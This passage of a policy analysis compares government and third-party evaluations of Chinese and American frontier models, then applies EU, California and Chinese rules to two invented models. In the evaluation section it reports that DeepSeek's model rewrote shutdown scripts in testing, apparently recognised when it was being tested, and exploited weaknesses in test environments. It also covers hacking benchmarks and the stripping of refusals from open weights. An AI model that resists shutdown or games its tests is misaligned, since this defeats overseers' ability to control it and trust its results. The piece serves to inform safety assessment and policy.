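CAISI, the US testing centre, has published the most detailed comparisons. CAISI (2026) tested the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI's method, which comes from school examinations, assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month gap comes from matching DeepSeek's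 score to that of GPT-5, an older American model.

The gap behind this average varies widely by subject. On a benchmark drawn from 285 hacking challenges, DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. The science gap may look small partly because both models are near the maximum score, and the questions test general science rather than weapons knowledge. The overall eight-month lag does not show that the lag in biology or chemistry is also eight months. None of the nine benchmarks tested for CBRN risks or examined the model's safeguards.

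CAISI is not neutral either, since its job includes comparing American models with their rivals. It left less room for bias by choosing its benchmarks before it had the results and including some that are not public.

The gap in hacking ability has since narrowed. CAISI published two further assessments in July, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports benchmark scores for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of the model by the security company Irregular.

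| Model | Test | Result | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | ExploitBench: 41 known software flaws to exploit | 21.4% | GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | ExploitBench | 32%; ran its own code on the target in none of 41 tasks | Did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 32-step attack on a simulated company network, ten attempts | Reached step 17 on average; finished once | Reached step 28.5 on average |
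| GLM-5.3 (eWeek) | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| GLM-5.3 (AsiaOne) | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | Completed three at least once | Still ahead |

These numbers are imprecise. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large to be noise, and Z.ai released the two models only two months apart.

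### Who answers the biology questions

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 also included a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, with no added filter. This fairly represents what a determined user can obtain, but it does not separate the effect of better-trained refusals from that of the filters. Much of the gap could therefore reflect differences between closed and open models rather than between American and Chinese ones.

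CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own online service, which is what China's filing procedure regulates. The service could have filters that block every question in CAISI's set. A Chinese chatbot can therefore meet all its legal requirements even if its underlying weights do badly in an American test.

American developers report their own findings in a different form. Anthropic's latest risk report, described in SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), classes help with biological weapons as a catastrophic harm. The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for a separate category of smaller harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Such a rating is the company's judgment of a whole situation, including its safeguards, so it cannot be compared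 with a score on a list of biology questions.

Anthropic also disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, and its staff were already using the more capable one heavily. Comparisons based on public models therefore understate how far ahead the leading American developers are.

Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because guardrails had stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

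### An index that covers both countries

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tracks models from both countries over time and can reveal trends that a single assessment would not. Its first edition, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered 15 developers and the areas of hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Concordia AI's May 2026 edition reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, however, the August edition reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform three weeks earlier, so some of the rise could come from changes in the tests.

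A model's biological risk index does not measure the probability of an attack, so a rise from 10 to 40 would not necessarily make an attack four times as likely. Crossing the threshold also has no automatic legal effect. No Chinese rule obliges a developer to respond, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute. European officials could, however, use the finding as a reason to examine a model more closely.

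### Why a model may refuse politics and answer biology

China's filing tests check public chatbots for political content but don't require questions about weapons, so a developer preparing for them will put more work into how its model handles political content than into weapons risks.

Political requests are also easier to recognise than requests about dangerous biology. Many contain a name, date or slogan that a keyword filter can catch, and the model can refuse the whole subject without becoming much less useful. Dangerous biology uses the same vocabulary as ordinary biology. A student, a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon might ask why an experiment failed, and a model that refused all three would be of little use in a laboratory. Concordia AI thought DeepSeek's model might lower barriers in areas including laboratory problems.

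The best data on this come from hacking tests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with a plainly stated malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. These tasks called for skills that were just as dangerous but didn't state a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

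There is less direct evidence on how often these models refuse political questions. In November 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking and other models, but this measures agreement with the Party's positions rather than refusals to answer. Neither the GLM-5.2 assessment nor Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek includes political questions. A tester could close this gap with little effort by asking the same model 300 political and 300 hazardous questions, once through the company's service and once by running the weights directly. Until someone does, it is reasonable to infer from how developers prepare Chinese models that they refuse political questions more reliably than weapons requests, but this has not been established.

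### Law or company choice?

Chinese law does not determine how models handle biology, since models released under the same law behave differently. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model had become substantially safer than its predecessor, although the two version numbers are less than four months apart and China introduced no duty to test for weapons risks in between. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights although no rule required it to.

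The American evidence is similar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added their extra weapons safeguards in 2025, when no federal law required them and California's act had not yet taken effect. The companies may have wanted to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits or regulation, and some of their staff plainly believed the danger was real.

Law can still have effects that these comparisons miss. An American company that sells in the EU has legal duties there, and it would probably use the same safeguards everywhere. A company may also act because it expects a rule. DeepSeek hired an outside assessor, which resembles what signatories to the EU's Code are asked to do, although DeepSeek has not signed it. The AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of such assessors.

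Comparing one company's models before and after a duty begins would be more informative than comparing countries. Older general-purpose models on the EU market must comply with the AI Act from August 2027, so testers could put the same questions to them early that year and again in the autumn. A company might still have improved its safeguards for other reasons.

### From a test score to an attack

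CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave equally detailed, correct ones.

Correct answers do not guarantee success in a laboratory, as the 2025 trial with novices showed, and a good score on a written test is weaker evidence than a trial. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure "uplift", the difference a model makes compared with working without it. NIST is accepting comments on a draft guide to the subject until 22 February 2027.

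Hacking tests are more realistic, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. A tester cannot do the same for a pathogen without coming uncomfortably close to making one. Even so, the simulated network that Kimi K3 completed once had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a way in. None of the assessments of Chinese models described here tests for nuclear or radiological risks.

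A model's behaviour can also distort test results. DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in tests of whether it would resist shutdown. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the true figures could be higher. The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could make it look more capable than it is. Concordia AI found few such shortcuts in practice but advised caution about the shutdown results.

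### After the weights are public

CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models. Its testers used only prompts, while a person with the weights can remove the refusals. Axios reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released. The company had reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security firms, but it can enforce that restriction only on its own service.

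Many of these tests also come too late to affect a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, but CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had no power to delay the release, though their findings could help companies prepare their defences.

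Testing before publication may matter most for biological risks. In the DeepSeek assessment, external guardrails improved the model's resistance to attack more in biology than in any other area, but those guardrails do not come with the weights.

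## Two example models under the three systems in December 2026

A developer's obligations before publishing weights depend on the model, the company's size and where it does business. Two invented models illustrate how the rules in force in December 2026 apply.

Model A is an open-weight chatbot from a Chinese company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion. It has 2.5 trillion parameters and was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company offers it in China, the EU and California, and has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. Model B is a biology model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations on DNA and protein sequences. It cannot write text, and its developer does not offer it to the public.

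For Model B, each column of the table assumes the developer is based in that place. "No rule" means no AI-specific duty applies, although general laws on terrorism or network security still do.

| Question | Model | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | A | Binding: provider of a public chatbot | Binding: provider of a model with systemic risk | Binding: large frontier developer |
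| | B | Binding: institution running an AI project that needs ethics review | No rule | No rule |
| What triggers a duty? | A | Binding: public launch; export of listed technology. Draft: export licence | Binding: more than 10^25 operations | Binding: more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| | B | Binding: start of the project | No rule | No rule |
| What must be done about weapons risks? | A | Voluntary: filter weapons material from training data | Binding: assess and reduce systemic risks. Voluntary: the Code's CBRN tests | Binding: publish and follow a safety framework |
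| | B | No rule | No rule | No rule; voluntary federal testing |
| What must be done to secure the model? | A | Voluntary: check for backdoors | Binding: "adequate" protection. Voluntary: the Code's detailed measures | Binding: describe protections and keep to them |
| | B | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Who checks and can punish? | A | Binding: the CAC can have the service suspended | Binding: the Commission can fine up to €60 million | Binding: the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
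| | B | Binding: an ethics committee reviews the project | No rule | No rule |

### Model A before and during training

The company's first EU duty can arise before the model exists. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company gives the expected computation to two significant figures, here 2.0 × 10^26, and explains how it estimated the figure.

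That is 20 times the threshold, so the training run passes 10^25 operations when it is 5% complete. The company could argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but this argument would probably fail. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold as well as how it performs on benchmarks.

A company with no products in the EU might argue that it isn't a provider until it launches one there. If it already planned a European release, it would gain little by waiting to notify the Commission. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the legal test, which could be months before the designation.

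California's SB 53 also applies once the company starts training, and requires it to publish a framework that covers risks from using the model internally. In China, an ethics committee may have to review the project before it proceeds, but no rule requires the company to tell officials how much computation it will use or to test for weapons risks.

### The launch

A company can launch a hosted chatbot in China in March and in Europe in June. Downloadable weights usually become available everywhere at once, so a company releasing them should complete all three sets of procedures first.

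In China, the chatbot needs a security assessment and a filing number. The company must also register the release of the weights with the commerce ministry, because Model A exceeds the draft export list's limits on both computation and parameters. When the revised catalogue takes effect, the company will also need a licence, which the ministry has promised to grant automatically for open releases. Xinhua reports that lightweight versions running on users' own devices would not count as exports of the large model. The company could therefore supply a small version for foreign phones without an export licence.

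Before launching in the EU, the company must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established there. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

The representative checks that the company has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This gives it some independence from the company. But the Act's fines for model providers fall on the company itself, so the Commission might still have to collect them from a company in China.

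Because the company has not signed the Code, the Commission also expects a report on how it will comply with the Act. According to the Commission's page for model providers, the company or its representative submits this report through EU SEND, a secure online system also used for notifications and incident reports. In California, the company publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases the model.

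### An attack with a downloaded copy

Suppose a group downloads Model A after the launch, retrains it to remove its refusals and uses its advice to make a nerve agent. Three people die in an attack in France. On 1 December, French police tell the company that its model was involved.

The Act requires Model A's developer to report a serious incident without undue delay. Because people have died, the Code would give a signatory until 11 December to send a first report. The developer does not have to meet that date, but would have trouble defending a much longer delay.

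California would probably not require a report, because three deaths fall well short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the attack had seriously injured 60 people, the company would have 15 days to report it.

Chinese rules don't clearly require a report in this case either. The Interim Measures require a provider to report illegal output from its own service, but the attackers ran their copy themselves. Different rules would apply to an intrusion into the company's servers. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* describes how Chinese regulators have clarified the reporting duties for infrastructure inside the country. Most network operators now have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, while the Code allows five days for theft of weights.

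The Commission would next ask whether the company had assessed the danger properly. If the company had tested Model A only with filters on its own servers, ignoring how people use downloaded weights, the Commission could treat this as a breach of the duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It could fine the company only if it found that the company had broken its duties intentionally or negligently, so an attack alone would not be enough.

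The maximum fine under the Act is €60 million, because the limit is 3% of the company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California could fine the company up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to run a test it had promised in its framework.

### When others host or modify the weights

A French cloud company that runs an unmodified copy of Model A does not become the model's provider. If the cloud company builds a medical assistant on the model, it may have separate duties as the provider of that AI system. The Chinese company is still responsible for the underlying model.

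A developer can shift that responsibility by clearly barring others from using its model in the EU. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company outside the EU that still builds the model into a product for the EU market may then have to take on the provider's role. That company would have duties for a model it did not train, and might lack the records needed to fulfil them. Model A's developer cannot shift responsibility this way while it sells its own chatbot in Europe.

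Retraining Model A can also make a company a new provider, but the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the model's training computation, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 5 × 10^25 operations for retraining without reaching that threshold, even though this is five times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The threshold is one-twentieth as high, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for a modifier that cannot estimate Model A's original training computation. A developer that discloses this figure may therefore help others avoid a provider's duties, though Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission judges each modification case by case.

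A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and additional training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The group in the nerve-agent example would have used only a tiny fraction of the computation needed to become a provider. The police could pursue its members for the attack, but the AI Office would deal with Model A's developer.

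In California, a start-up that only hosts Model A has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. If the start-up fine-tunes the model, its position is less clear, because lawyers could disagree about whether the computing power used in the Chinese company's original training counts towards the start-up's total. Even if it did, the state could fine the start-up under the act only if its revenue were above $500 million.

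### Can California reach a Chinese developer?

The EU's rules apply to a foreign company that offers a model in the EU in the course of business, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". SB 53 has no equally explicit rule on foreign developers. It defines frontier developers by the models they train, and large ones also by their revenue, without requiring them to have headquarters in California or the United States.

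Model A's developer therefore fits the definition. Its chatbot also serves people in California, which gives the state's courts a good reason to hear a case against the developer. If the company had only put the weights on a Chinese website and did no business in California, it could argue more convincingly that California's courts had no authority over it.

California could try to collect a penalty from the company's American income or assets, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce a fine owed to a US state. The threat of losing business is probably a stronger incentive to comply, since large American customers will want to know whether their supplier follows the law. Similar questions will arise under New York's and Illinois's laws from January 2027, and a foreign developer could contest each state's authority separately.

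### One file for several regulators

The company can use much of the same evidence in the EU and California. Both require it to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, tests for them, uses outside evaluators, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model. It would make sense to write one detailed file to the standard of the EU's Code and adapt shorter documents from it for California, New York and Illinois.

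However, the company can't simply publish its EU file in California, because the framework it gives the AI Office under the Code is unredacted and includes sensitive security details, while SB 53 requires a public document. Publishing the file could also make an internal target enforceable. Suppose the company sets a target in its EU file of reviewing employees' access to the weights every month, although the Code calls for a review only every six months. If the company copies that target into its California framework and then misses a review, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Companies may therefore promise less in public than they do in practice.

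China's filing tests overlap much less with the others. Questions about the political system can't show whether a model could help make a nerve agent. Companies can still reuse some technical work. Records of training data can support both the explanation that Chinese inspectors may request and the summary that the EU requires companies to publish. Checks for backdoors can also serve as evidence of cybersecurity protection under the AI Act.

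The company should compare these documents before releasing them. If its public EU summary mentioned a dataset that Chinese officials class as "important data", the officials could use that mention as evidence that exporting the model requires a licence.

### Where duties conflict

The most serious conflict would come if the AI Office asked for test records stored in China. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement also covers administrative regulators, so the ban could apply to the AI Office. The company would need to seek approval while the EU's deadline was running, and the EU could fine it if it did not answer.

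On 19 August 2026, China's justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction abroad in its inquiry into the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The ministry objected to the EU's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with state support for companies. The finding does not apply to the AI Act, but the ministry relied on general regulations against improper foreign jurisdiction and could use them again if the AI Office demanded records from China.

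Giving European officials access to the model would not necessarily break the export rules. Xinhua reports that the commerce ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Access through a programming interface does not count as exporting the model, so the company could keep an unreleased version, without safeguards, on servers in China and let European evaluators send it questions. Sending the evaluators that version's weights would be much riskier, because the exemption for published weights would not cover them. The AI Office can also ask for source code, which is harder to provide without transferring technology.

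The representative could reduce these problems by holding the main documents in the EU before any investigation begins. The company would still have to clear the transfer under Chinese law, but it could do so without a deadline from Brussels. This would not help after an incident, when the AI Office would need new logs and test results.

The conflict with California law is smaller because the state mostly asks for summaries. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets, information that would endanger security, and anything federal or state law requires them to withhold, but it has no exception for Chinese secrecy rules. The company can usually avoid a conflict by describing its methods without including protected data, though this leaves outsiders with less evidence to check its claims.

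### Model B falls between the rules

Model B is much smaller than Model A but could pose a greater biological risk, depending on what it can design. Its training used 5 × 10^23 operations, five times the level that the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, but it is too specialised to count as one.

Adding a text interface to Model B would probably not change much. Even if the model became versatile enough to count as general-purpose, its training would have used only a twentieth of the computation that creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, but only if the developer had placed it on the EU market, which it has not done so far.

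SB 53's threshold is 200 times Model B's training computation, so the law does not cover it. Trump's June order does not apply either, because its trigger is a model's ability to hack computers. The new DNA screening policy will affect Model B's users only if they have federal life-science funding.

In China, the filing procedure does not apply because the public cannot use the model. An ethics committee may review the project but does not have to test for weapons risks. The Biosecurity Law could also apply if officials treat the work as biotechnology research. If the developer wanted to send the model abroad, the draft export list might apply. It would restrict large models trained on important data "whatever their size", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Officials would have to decide whether a specialised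 biology model counts as a "large model".

Model B exceeds the biological threshold in Biden's revoked order fivefold. The developer might have disputed that the order's broader definition covered such a specialised model, but the threshold would still have given officials a reason to ask about it. No current American rule requires anyone to report Model B.

Even if Model B's developer never sold it to the public, it could license the model to Model A's provider, which could connect it to its chatbot. Model A's provider would then have to consider the combination when it assessed CBRN risks in the EU. Model B's developer, which knows most about what the tool can do, would still have no duty under the Act's model rules to test it first.
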